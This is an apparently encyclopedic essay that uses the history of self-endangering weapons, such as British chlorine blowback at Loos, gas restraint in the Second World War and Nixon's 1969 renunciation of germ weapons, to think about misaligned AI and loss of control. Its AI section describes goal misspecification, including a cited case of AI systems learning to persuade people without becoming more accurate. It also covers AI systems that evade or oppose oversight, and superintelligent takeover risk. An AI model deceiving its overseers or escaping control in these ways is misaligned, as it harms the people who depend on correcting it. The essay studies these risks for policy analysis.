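# Weapons that endanger their own users as precedents for misaligned AI

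## What it means for a weapon to endanger its own user

A self-endangering weapon is one whose development, possession or use can seriously harm its own side even if no enemy chooses to strike back. In the best-known case, the wind blows poison gas back over the troops who released it. Germs can infect the army that spread them, and a nuclear warhead can explode on the airfield where its owners store it. A weapon's "own side" includes the soldiers who fire it, factory workers, and families who live near test sites. A few weapons endanger the whole country, including its leaders.

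Governments have built many weapons that endanger their own users, used some of them, and occasionally given one up altogether, as the United States did with germ weapons in 1969. This history has drawn new attention because some researchers and former officials fear that a very capable AI system could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that the makers would be among the victims. If they are right, how governments have treated these weapons may help predict how they will treat AI. The strength of the comparison depends on what endangered whom in each case, and on why governments acted as they did.

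### What does not count

When a user suffers retaliation, the harm comes from an enemy's decision to answer an attack. A government that holds back its missiles because the other side would fire too is afraid of the enemy, and the missiles themselves may be quite safe to own. *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on military technology from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". The threat of a counterattack can persuade a rival not to launch, but it can't prevent an accident caused by a faulty switch.

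Some cases are hard to classify. Podvig (2025) sorts nuclear incidents partly by what they could have led to. Some, mostly false alarms and breaches of command procedure, could plausibly have started a chain of events ending in nuclear use. Others were accidents that could have detonated a warhead, though in most cases the detonation would probably not have led to escalation. An accidental detonation at home clearly endangers the weapon's owner. A false alarm is a mixed case, because the error comes from the owner's equipment but much of the harm would come from the enemy's response.

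Theft and mutiny are a separate problem. If a rebel seizes a tank and turns it on the barracks, the tank still works as its designers intended, and the remedy is better guards and locks. The term "loss of control" can mislead here. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that in defence circles it can mean that an adversary has gained control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon. Writers on AI usually mean that nobody controls the system.

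A weapon does not endanger its user, in this sense, merely by working badly. American submarines entered the Pacific war with torpedoes that often ran too deep or failed to explode, and these faults led to American deaths mainly by leaving enemy ships afloat. In October 1944, a torpedo from the submarine USS *Tang* curved round and sank the *Tang*. That was self-endangerment, and it required no decision by the Japanese. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, draws similar distinctions for AI. It separates unreliable systems, which invent facts or write flawed code, from systems that escape human control, and it puts deliberate misuse in another category.

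### How the harm gets home

A weapon can harm its own side in at least eight ways.

| Way | How the harm reaches the owner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Wind or water carries the agent back | Chlorine from British cylinders at Loos in 1915 drifted over British troops |
| Contagion | Infection passes from the target's people to the attacker's | A plague strain, released on an enemy city, travels home with the soldiers |
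| Accident | The weapon detonates, leaks or falls by mistake | A US bomber carrying hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 |
| Deliberate surrender of control | The owner sets up a response that people may be unable to call off | The Soviet "dead hand", which partly automated the order to launch |
| Damage to the whole planet | Effects on the climate reach attacker and target alike | Smoke from burning cities ruins harvests everywhere ("nuclear winter") |
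| Harm knowingly accepted | Officials expect some injury to their own people and go ahead | Fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada settled on American towns |
| Small chance of total catastrophe | An unlikely event would kill everyone | The worry, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere |
| Purposes of its own | The weapon is an animal, person or machine with aims that differ from its owner's | War elephants panicked and trampled the army that brought them |

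A single kind of weapon may endanger its user in several of these ways. Germ weapons can infect the user's own side through contagion, but they can also escape by accident, as in the worst known Soviet case. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people. Washington and Moscow argued about the incident through the 1980s, according to the National Security Archive. Anthrax very rarely spreads from person to person, so the deaths are weak evidence about whether a contagious weapon would have spread back to the side that used it.

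The route by which a weapon endangers its owner determines what the owner can do about the danger. A commander with gas cylinders can wait for a favorable wind. Engineers can add another safety device to a bomb, though the margin may be thin. An evaluation of the Goldsboro accident by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that a single switch in its "safe" position had prevented a major catastrophe (National Security Archive). Neither remedy is much use against smoke in the upper atmosphere, which an attacker can be sure of avoiding only by not burning cities.

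### Misaligned AI, loss of control and superintelligence

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Here, a system has a goal if it behaves in ways that steer towards some outcome, whether or not it has any inner experience.

Goals go wrong in ordinary life for much the same reason. Suppose a company wants its customers helped, and pays its telephone staff for every call they finish. Staff finish more calls by keeping them short and hanging up on anyone with a complicated problem, because the company is paying for finished calls as a stand-in for helped customers. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version goal misspecification. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing people that they were right without becoming right more often.

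A system can also learn the wrong lesson even when its trainers specify the goal properly. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody could have told which goal the agent had learned by watching it in training, because fetching the coin and going to that spot looked the same. Neither failure involves any ill will. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, borrow the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison to people who flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam without hating the ants that live there.

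A misaligned system with modest abilities is mostly a nuisance, because its operators can notice the problem and switch it off. The serious worry is superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, which would do most such tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence might be as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs or fieldmice.

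Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system that acts against their wishes, though definitions vary considerably. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that did not follow its operators' instructions for an afternoon might meet that definition. Bengio and colleagues require that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Only loss of control in this stricter sense resembles the worst entries in the table.

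People can also lose control of AI systems that don't resist them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats a distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could cause people to lose control even if no AI gains it. Misalignment is therefore one of several ways to lose control, though it most resembles a weapon turning on its owner.

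Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Why people compare AI with weapons

People usually compare AI with the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and finds broadly similar reasons for the comparison across them. Both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful as well as military uses, and could harm whole societies. The competition between the United States and China also reminds people of the Cold War.

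In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks this comparison has prevailed over all other analogies for AI, of which there are at least fifty. People who make the comparison usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making its rivals' nuclear forces vulnerable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, spells out this assumption in order to argue against racing.

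Critics reply that AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. It consists largely of software, which inspectors cannot count like missiles, and private companies lead its development. There is also no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but defends the comparison because nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry and examples of failed policies to avoid, and because it makes bold proposals respectable. This is a fair defence of using the analogy to design policy. The analogy is less useful for predicting what governments will do, because a prediction from precedent requires the cases to be alike in whatever drove the earlier decisions.

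In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne calls a nuclear weapon an instrument rather than an agent, because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Browne still considers the threats from nuclear weapons and superintelligent AI similar in scale. But on this view, the bomb is a poor model for how AI might harm its owner, and war elephants or mercenaries may be closer.

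Much of the nuclear comparison does not concern danger to the owner. For example, Gibbons likens the heads of AI companies to a president who can order a nuclear launch alone, but the harm discussed comes mainly from people who misuse the models after release. Rendall and colleagues do address danger to the builder. They name three risks of an AI race: falling behind a rival, starting a war, and losing control of the technology. They regard the first two as familiar from earlier arms races and the third as new.

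CNAS had treated loss of control as almost routine. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, its report predicted that the American security establishment would lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". CNAS and Rendall and colleagues disagree partly because they mean different things by loss of control. CNAS had in mind accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions, which have plenty of precedents, while Rendall and colleagues mean control passing to something cleverer than its makers, for which there is little precedent.

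### Four questions for every case

A weapon that endangered its owner is a useful precedent only if the danger made some difference to what the owner did. Four questions help to establish that:

1. Who on the user's own side was at risk?
2. Did the people who made the decision know?
3. Did the danger change the decision?
4. What else explains the decision?

It matters who was at risk because the people who decide are often not the people who suffer. A general who exposes conscripts to gas runs no personal risk and may count their injuries among the battle's expected losses, whereas a minister whose own family would starve has a personal stake in the decision. Establishing what the decision-makers knew requires evidence from the time, since scientists may have understood a hazard that the cabinet never heard about, and a hazard that looks obvious today may have been a guess then. The danger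 can also change a decision without leading to renunciation, which is a state's choice to give up a weapon entirely, including stocks and development. A government might keep the weapon but never use it, or pay for a safer design, or it might carry on as before.

Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part. Suppose a government has poison gas throughout a war and never uses it. The enemy also has gas and would retaliate, and the government's own infantry would have to advance through the contaminated ground. Fear of either danger could explain the restraint, and an outside observer would see the same unused stockpile in both cases.

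The two fears often occur together because rivals usually want a weapon that is powerful enough to alarm its owner. CNAS observes that proliferation almost invariably follows close behind innovation. By the time a government has to decide whether to use the weapon, an enemy may well have it too.

To separate fear of the weapon itself from fear of the enemy, a historian needs a case in which only one was present. If a government held back even though the enemy could not retaliate, danger from the weapon becomes a better explanation, although expense, law, public disgust or military uselessness could also explain it. If it still held back after engineers had removed the danger to friendly troops, fear of the enemy looks more likely. Such cases are scarce, but timing can also help, for instance when a government changes course soon after learning of a hazard while the enemy's arsenal stays the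 same. Papers from before the decision can help too, and they deserve more trust than memoirs because officials who have given up a weapon can afterwards choose the most flattering motive. Some doubt will remain because, as Hatz notes, history cannot be rerun with one cause removed.

Fear of retaliation restrains a government only if some enemy is able and willing to retaliate, but a misaligned AI system could ruin its builder even if every rival did nothing. If governments held back from earlier weapons mainly because they feared retaliation, their restraint is weak evidence that governments will hold back from dangerous AI.

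## Poison gas: drift onto one's own troops and restraint in the Second World War

The chlorine that British forces released at Loos in 1915 injured more than two thousand of their own soldiers, many of them through blowback, the physical return of a weapon's effect to its own side. In the Second World War, the warring powers built up more gas than all the armies of the First had used, but they used almost none of it on battlefields in Europe. Soldiers' aversion to gas after experiences like Loos explains only a small part of this restraint.

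### How a gas cloud comes back

The German army made the first large attack with lethal gas at Ypres in April 1915. Its shells held too little gas to poison a wide area, so the chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from steel cylinders in the front trench. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that this method relied entirely on the air to carry the gas to the enemy. The men who opened the valves were closer to the gas than anyone else.

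A gas cloud travels at roughly the speed of the wind. If the front lines are 200 metres apart, a breeze of two metres a second carries the gas across in under two minutes. At half a metre a second the crossing takes nearly seven minutes, and a wind that weak can easily turn or die before the gas arrives. A strong wind is steadier but thins the gas on the way. Front lines also bend, so a wind that blows straight at the enemy on one stretch may blow along the friendly trench on the next.

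The stability of the air, meaning how readily it mixes up and down, also matters. On a sunny day the ground warms the air above it, which rises and takes the gas with it. On a calm night the coldest air stays at the bottom, so chlorine, which is heavier than air, stays near the ground and sinks into trenches. By 1916 armies preferred to release gas at night for this reason, but the same stable air would also keep the gas concentrated if the wind turned and blew it back over their own troops.

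At Ypres the Germans had enough cylinders in place by mid-February and then waited until 22 April for the right weather. Allied shells burst some of the cylinders in the meantime.

Gas shells reduced the danger by releasing the gas on the enemy's side. The Livens projector, a British weapon of 1917, did the same by throwing drums of gas a kilometre or more. According to SIPRI, artillery delivered about half of the gas used in 1915 and 94 per cent in 1918. But gas from a shell can still drift, and mustard gas, which the Germans introduced in July 1917, added a hazard that did not depend on the wind. It is an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lingers on the ground, so an army that fires it at a village cannot safely march through afterwards. German gunners used it on the flanks of an attack and on ground their side did not want to occupy.

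### Loos, 25 September 1915

The British made their first gas attack at Loos. They used 5,100 cylinders holding 140 tons of chlorine, according to *The Battle of Loos, 1915*. *World War I Battle Of Loos* reports that the release began at about 5:50 a.m. and the infantry followed some forty minutes later. In some places the wind blew the gas back into the British trenches. In others, according to the National Army Museum, it hung in no man's land, where one officer could see no more than ten yards and could not find his landmarks.

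Both accounts of the battle give 2,632 British gas casualties, and *World War I Battle Of Loos* records seven deaths among them. SIPRI gives about 2,500 casualties, with ten deaths and fifty-five severe cases. Some of the men, who had poor masks, seem to have walked into gas that had stopped halfway, so not all of the casualties were from blowback in the strict sense.

The men at risk were infantry and the engineers who worked the cylinders. The timetable had gaps that only a meteorologist could fill at the last moment, so their commanders certainly knew that the wind mattered. But the British lost about 59,000 men killed, wounded or missing in the whole battle, and their own gas caused fewer than one in twenty of those casualties. The gas also helped the British, and the chief of the German General Staff blamed it for the loss of his forward positions along twelve kilometres of front.

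The British continued to use gas cylinders, and used them more than any other army, because the wind on the Western Front was usually behind them. In 1918 they were planning to release 5,800 tons of gas from railway trucks. Danger to friendly troops was one reason armies changed how they delivered gas. Cylinders were also heavy, men had to dig them in at night, and an offensive could not wait indefinitely for a favourable wind. The amount of gas fired by the artillery of all armies rose from about 1,900 tons in 1915 to 55,000 tons in 1918.

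SIPRI uses Loos to illustrate why field commanders disliked gas. Preparing an attack filled their trenches with unreliable, hazardous equipment, and when the attack began, much of the gas seemed to blow straight back at them.

### Why gas stayed in store

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but allowed states to own it, and many signatories reserved the right to reply in kind. Britain and Germany both reaffirmed the ban in September 1939, then manufactured gas for years. SIPRI estimates wartime stocks at about 135,000 tons of agent for the United States, 70,000 for Germany and 35,000 for Britain. Only Germany had the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which kill in very small doses by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles. The Allies did not know about them (International Churchill Society, 2022).

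Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why none of this came into general use. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on the Allies and chemical warfare, holds that enemy use was always going to be the trigger for Western use. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes Churchill's statement of the policy: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, testified after the war that sensible army men thought gas warfare "utterly insane" once the Allies controlled the air. About 25 million Germans still had no gas mask in 1945. The Allies planned to answer any German use of gas in Normandy with two raids on German cities within forty-eight hours, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas.

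Some of this fear rested on a mistake, so a government can evidently be deterred by a weapon that its enemy doesn't have. German experts noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing about insecticides, which are chemically close to nerve agents, and concluded that the Americans had nerve agents too. The Americans were actually hiding their work on DDT.

However, the threat of retaliation can restrain only those who would otherwise want to attack, and many soldiers saw little use for gas. Germany's early victories depended on speed. Gas would have slowed its columns by contaminating the ground ahead of them, and the extra masks, decontaminants and medical supplies would have clogged roads that were already inadequate. Poland and France, fighting on their own soil, would have poisoned their own civilians. The history blog essay *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) argues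 more broadly that modern armies do without gas because it doesn't work in the way they fight. Most of these drawbacks for the user have nothing to do with the wind. SIPRI includes the unpredictable hazard to friendly troops downwind in a long list that also covers supply, training and command.

Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) looks instead at what each armed service believed about the right way to fight. Neither army believed in gas. The British army disliked interference from civilian chemists and looked down on technical officers, and the German army prized manoeuvre, which gas impeded. Legro's best evidence comes from accidents. In September 1939 Polish mustard gas at a bridge near Jaslo injured a group of German soldiers and killed one or two. The German high command assumed that nobody in authority had ordered it, and General Halder, the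 army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. The Royal Air Force, however, believed in bombing cities, and when German bombers overshot their targets and hit London by mistake one night in August 1940, Churchill called for a raid on Berlin the next day.

The most plausible way blowback could have encouraged restraint is through the officers' dislike of gas that Legro describes. If they disliked it in 1939 partly because it had drifted into their own trenches at Loos in 1915, then that experience had some influence on the later war, even if nobody mentioned it in a meeting. But the grievances Legro lists are mostly about chemists, privileges and the disruption of a familiar battlefield. Injuries from friendly gas may have been part of that disruption, but it is hard to believe they were most of it.

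The political scientist Richard Price puts more weight on morality. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (2009) explains why gas, among countless new weapons, acquired a special stigma by tracing how people came to regard it as illegitimate. Price's shorter account, *The World's Red Line* (The American Legion), adds that the taboo owed much to campaigners, treaties inspired by fear for civilians, power politics and some lucky timing. President Roosevelt hated gas. The Scottish newspaper The Herald quotes the response of Major General Henderson, chief of staff to the head of the British army, to a proposal to use gas first. He said that some people would wonder "whether it really mattered which side won".

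Ordinary soldiers were less opposed to using gas. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, in which up to 91 per cent supported using gas against Japan. Most of them, 67 per cent of the whole sample, wanted it only in retaliation, so a weak taboo on using gas first may have survived. The German government was murdering prisoners with gas on an enormous scale, so it had no general moral objection to it. Hitler's reported aversion to gas in battle probably came more from his own exposure to British mustard gas in October 1918.

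Unreadiness explains why armies did not use gas in the first years of the war better than it explains their restraint in the last. Britain had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas in the summer of 1940, and the German army lacked enough protective equipment to start a gas war in Poland or France. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that many of Germany's newest agents were not yet in deliverable form, and that shortages of raw materials later held back production. By 1944, though, Germany had about six months' supply of chemical weapons. Unreadiness also partly reflected armies' limited interest in gas, since armies that badly wanted it would have prepared sooner.

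### Churchill's question and two invasions

In the summer of 1944 German flying bombs were falling on London and the British expected rockets to follow. On 6 July Churchill wrote to General Ismay, his military adviser, that in a few weeks he might ask the armed forces to "drench Germany with poison gas". Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) describes what followed. Churchill believed the Germans had held back only because they feared retaliation, and wanted the matter "studied in cold blood by sensible people". On 26 July the chiefs of staff advised against gas on military grounds alone. Churchill replied three days later that he was "not at all convinced", but he gave way.

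Legro traces the chiefs' objection largely to the air force, which did not want to replace loads of high explosive and incendiaries, whose effects it knew, with gas. Churchill was proposing to drop the gas on Germany from aircraft, far from most British soldiers. The proposal failed even though the gas was unlikely to drift back onto British troops as it had at Loos.

In 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas on the invaders even if they had not used it first. The director of home defence objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its word, and that retaliation would be very serious on an overcrowded island. Churchill agreed with Dill. SIPRI thinks the British would probably have sprayed mustard gas from aircraft over English beaches where their own troops would have been fighting. If fear of harming one's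 own side were a strong restraint, it should have been strongest here, yet both Dill and Churchill favoured using gas first.

Germany faced a similar choice in Normandy in June 1944, with far more gas and an enemy crowded onto open sand. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American landings, thought that even a light sprinkling of gas would have made the Americans lose their foothold on Omaha Beach, but Germany did not use it. By then Allied bombers could reach almost any German city, whereas in 1940 both sides were still reluctant to bomb civilians and the British expected their masks to save many lives. This difference fits quite well with the idea that fear of retaliation restrained Germany, but it is not conclusive. The British never had to carry out their plan, and Germany in 1944 was also short of petrol, protective clothing and gas masks for the horses its transport depended on.

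### Ethiopia and China

Italy and Japan did use gas, against opponents who could do little to retaliate. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol without reservation in 1928, but in the winter of 1935–36 its aircraft attacked Ethiopian forces with tear gas, then with mustard bombs, and finally with mustard sprayed from tanks under the wings. The spray was by far the most effective. Italian commanders used it to protect the flanks of their columns, to make the town of Korem unusable as a communications centre, and to break up retreating armies. Soviet writers attributed 15,000 of about 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties to chemical weapons, though other estimates of their effect on the war vary.

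Japan used gas in China from 1937. At Ichang in October 1941, Japanese artillery and aircraft attacked Chinese troops, who were barefoot or in straw sandals, with a mixture of mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent. The attack reportedly caused 1,600 gas casualties, 600 of them fatal.

Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, although the wind was as unpredictable there as in France. Italy avoided the problem by spraying from the air, well away from its own infantry, but the other European powers also had aircraft and spray tanks and could have done the same. Japan often did not take this precaution. In one attack in July 1938, its troops lit between 6,000 and 7,000 candles of an irritant smoke along about five kilometres of front and advanced behind the drifting cloud, a method similar to the one used at Loos. The smoke was meant to disable rather than kill, which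 made a change of wind less dangerous to the Japanese, but it did kill some of the Chinese.

Japan's conduct towards different enemies is better evidence still, because the army that gassed the Chinese mostly refrained against the Americans. During the battle for the Mariana Islands in 1944, its general staff asked to start using gas, but the prime minister, General Tojo, refused. That summer Japan withdrew its chemical stocks from the forward areas to avoid provoking the United States. A few desperate local commanders had used gas against Americans earlier, including on Guadalcanal. Fear of American retaliation is an obvious explanation for the general restraint, although Japan also had most of its chemical equipment in China and few ships to move it.

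People who cannot retaliate with gas usually cannot protect themselves from it either. The Ethiopians and Chinese had hardly any masks or protective clothing, so gas was both safer to use against them and more effective. These cases are therefore evidence against blowback as a major cause of restraint, but they do not show whether armies held back because they feared retaliation or because they thought gas would be useless against a well-equipped enemy.

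The United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945, even though Germany had surrendered and Japan could not strike back at American cities. General Marshall, the army chief of staff, was interested in using it against Japanese troops in caves. But the Americans had too little gas in the Pacific, and making up the shortage would have taken about forty-eight shiploads. They also worried about reprisals against Chinese and Korean civilians, and Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, was opposed. Firebombing was already destroying Japanese cities, and then the atomic bomb became available.

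Judging by these cases, blowback played a small part in the restraint of 1939–45. It gave commanders one more reason to dislike a weapon they already found slow and troublesome. It did not deter governments that saw a large advantage in using gas and little risk of retaliation.

### Harm from gas that nobody used

Keeping gas for retaliation was dangerous in itself. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour of Bari, in Allied-held Italy, and hit the *John Harvey*, an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The Allies had brought the bombs in case Germany started a gas war. Mustard spread through the water, where many sailors were swimming, and drifted over the town.

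Legro puts the dead at about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, but the explosions and fires of the raid also killed many people. Mustard is usually said to have killed a little over eighty Allied servicemen and merchant sailors. Secrecy made matters worse, because doctors who did not know about the cargo left survivors in contaminated clothes. The German raid released the Allies' own mustard, though no German had chosen to use gas.

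The Allied command knew the risk. It censored news of the accident, and when the secret clearly would not hold, the Combined Chiefs of Staff drafted a statement that called it "a calculated risk" and repeated the existing policy. The Allies continued to keep gas ready for retaliation.

Armies also exposed their own men deliberately. The American military tested mustard gas and lewisite on about 60,000 of its servicemen during the war, according to a 1993 Institute of Medicine report. Most received drops on the skin, but at least 4,000 entered gas chambers or crossed contaminated ground, often to test protective clothing. Those in charge expected and accepted injuries, as officials later did with soldiers at nuclear tests.

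After the war the victors sank much of the leftover gas at sea, where it burned fishermen in the Baltic and off Japan for decades. The United States nonetheless kept a chemical arsenal, even when it gave up germ weapons in 1969.

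## Germ weapons and the American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons because they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He added that they might cause epidemics around the world and damage the health of future generations. Danger to the user had been a minor reason for restraint with poison gas, but Nixon publicly gave their uncontrollability as the reason for giving up germ weapons altogether.

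Fear of uncontrolled spread fitted the American arsenal badly, because none of the human diseases in it passes readily from person to person. In their secret papers, officials wrote more about how little use the weapons were than about this danger. The fear probably contributed to the decision to renounce them, but the other reasons would probably have been enough without it.

### Contagion, drift and persistence

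A weapon spreads uncontrollably when it harms people or places beyond the attacker's target and the attacker cannot stop it. Germs do this most dramatically through contagion, when each patient infects others. Suppose an attack infects 1,000 people and each patient infects three more on average, as can happen with smallpox where few people are immune. The fifth round of transmission then infects 243,000 people. If every ten patients instead infect only one other person on average, the outbreak dies out after adding about 111 cases to the original 1,000.

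Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so its victims in war would mostly be those who breathed in the original cloud of spores. An attacker who could predict where the cloud would go could roughly predict the casualties. But such a cloud can travel a long way. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, describes American trials from 1964 in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), his review of Ed Regis's history of the American germ-weapons programme. A jet sprayed live bacteria over the Pacific at night, upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

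Germs can also outlast the attack. Anthrax spores survive in soil for decades, and British wartime tests left the Scottish island of Gruinard off limits until 1990. Other germs live in animals. If an attack introduced one to the rodents, livestock or mosquitoes of a new region, people there, including any occupying soldiers the attacker sent, might keep catching it for years.

### What the United States had stockpiled

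The American germ weapons programme began in 1942. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an army complex with laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a testing ground at Dugway in Utah and a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. By the late 1960s the army had chosen five microbes and two toxins (poisons made by living things) for use against people.

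| Agent | Intended effect | Spread between people | Other ways to escape control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Death | Very rare | Spores persist in soil |
| Tularemia | Death | None known | Lives in rodents, rabbits and ticks |
| Brucellosis | Long fever | Very rare | Lives in cattle, pigs and goats |
| Q fever | Fever | Very rare | Lives in livestock and survives in dust |
| Venezuelan equine encephalitis | Fever | Not by ordinary contact | Mosquitoes carry it among horses and people |
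| Botulinum toxin | Death | None | Cannot reproduce |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxin B | Severe sickness for hours or days | None | Cannot reproduce |

The American germ arsenal was small. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the options paper for Nixon, listed only eight aircraft sprayers and no missiles ready to carry germs. But small amounts of germs can cause widespread harm, and the Pine Bluff factory could start production within thirty days.

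Tucker calls the stated reasons for giving up these weapons "demonstrably false", because years of trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably and none of them was contagious. This is a good answer to the fear of a global epidemic among people but a weaker one to the fear of lasting damage, because four of the five microbes live in animals. A trial with caged monkeys on tugboats can measure how far a cloud travels, but not what a germ will do in a continent's wildlife over ten years.

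The army also kept wheat rust, a crop-destroying fungus whose spores blow from field to field. It was perhaps the weapon in the arsenal most likely to keep spreading on its own, and the United States was itself one of the world's largest wheat growers. A National Security Council staff summary put the cost of replacing 16 tons of it a year at $800,000.

### The review, from April to November

Germ weapons had attracted little attention in Washington until chemical weapons became controversial. In 1968 a nerve-gas test at Dugway went wrong and killed some 3,000 sheep. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and protest was growing. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, for a review of both chemical and germ weapons. Laird expected criticism of the weapons to increase, according to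 *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). Kissinger agreed, and on 28 May he ordered a study titled National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59).

The pressure grew in July, when a nerve gas leak at an American depot on Okinawa exposed about two dozen Americans and Britain proposed a treaty banning germ weapons.

That summer a panel of the president's science advisers recommended that the United States renounce offensive germ warfare and destroy its stocks. The scientists worried that microbes might mutate after release or settle permanently in wild animals. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pressed their recommendations on Kissinger in October.

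The Pentagon submitted its contribution late, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the papers. The Pentagon was also divided, and two of its papers reached opposite conclusions about whether an attacker could control the effects of germ weapons.

Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the minutes of a meeting on 30 October at which officials reviewed a draft of the options. Kissinger asked why the country would need germs if it was already using nuclear weapons. Admiral Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether they could be sure that an epidemic in Western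 Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered that "the population could be prepared" and moved on to the Soviet threat.

The final options paper, dated 10 November, set out arguments for and against each choice. It gave three arguments for keeping lethal germs: they might deter an enemy from using its own, the capability would take years to rebuild, and keeping it as a hedge would cost little. The first objection was that control over the area of effect was uncertain, though a footnote said tests had shown control to be possible except in a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The other objections were that the United States did not need lethal germs to deter anyone and that keeping them would hinder arms control.

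The paper treated incapacitating germs separately. The arguments for them were that they might weaken an island's defenders before a landing and might be more humane than bombs. The arguments against were their doubtful value as a deterrent, the likelihood that most countries would consider their first use illegal, and the danger that an enemy would not distinguish them from lethal germs. The paper did not list uncontrollability among these objections, although all three incapacitating microbes live in animals. If lasting infection of wildlife had been a leading concern, it should have come up here.

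By the time the National Security Council met on 18 November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep only defensive research. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued that the stockpile deterred attack and that losing it could be catastrophic. The stockpile held pounds of germs rather than tons, and the agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. If Pine Bluff closed, reopening it would take two to three years.

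No one at the meeting supported Wheeler, and he did not press his case hard. DuBridge said that scientists did not know how the germs would spread and were unsure about epidemics. Laird said that germ weapons did not deter. Wheeler later conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about germ weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like a small defensive research programme.

Nixon announced the decision a week later. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the secret order that put it into effect, renounced every method of germ warfare but allowed offensive research needed to work out defences. The memorandum gave no reasons, so the language about global epidemics comes only from the public statement. Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

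### Why Nixon gave them up

The programme had already harmed some Americans. Three workers at Fort Detrick had died of infections they caught there, and Seventh-day Adventist soldiers had volunteered to inhale the bacteria that cause Q fever. If the United States had used the weapons, troops and allies near the target would have been most at risk on the American side. The decision-makers knew that germs might spread, though DuBridge's remarks suggest that they did not know how far.

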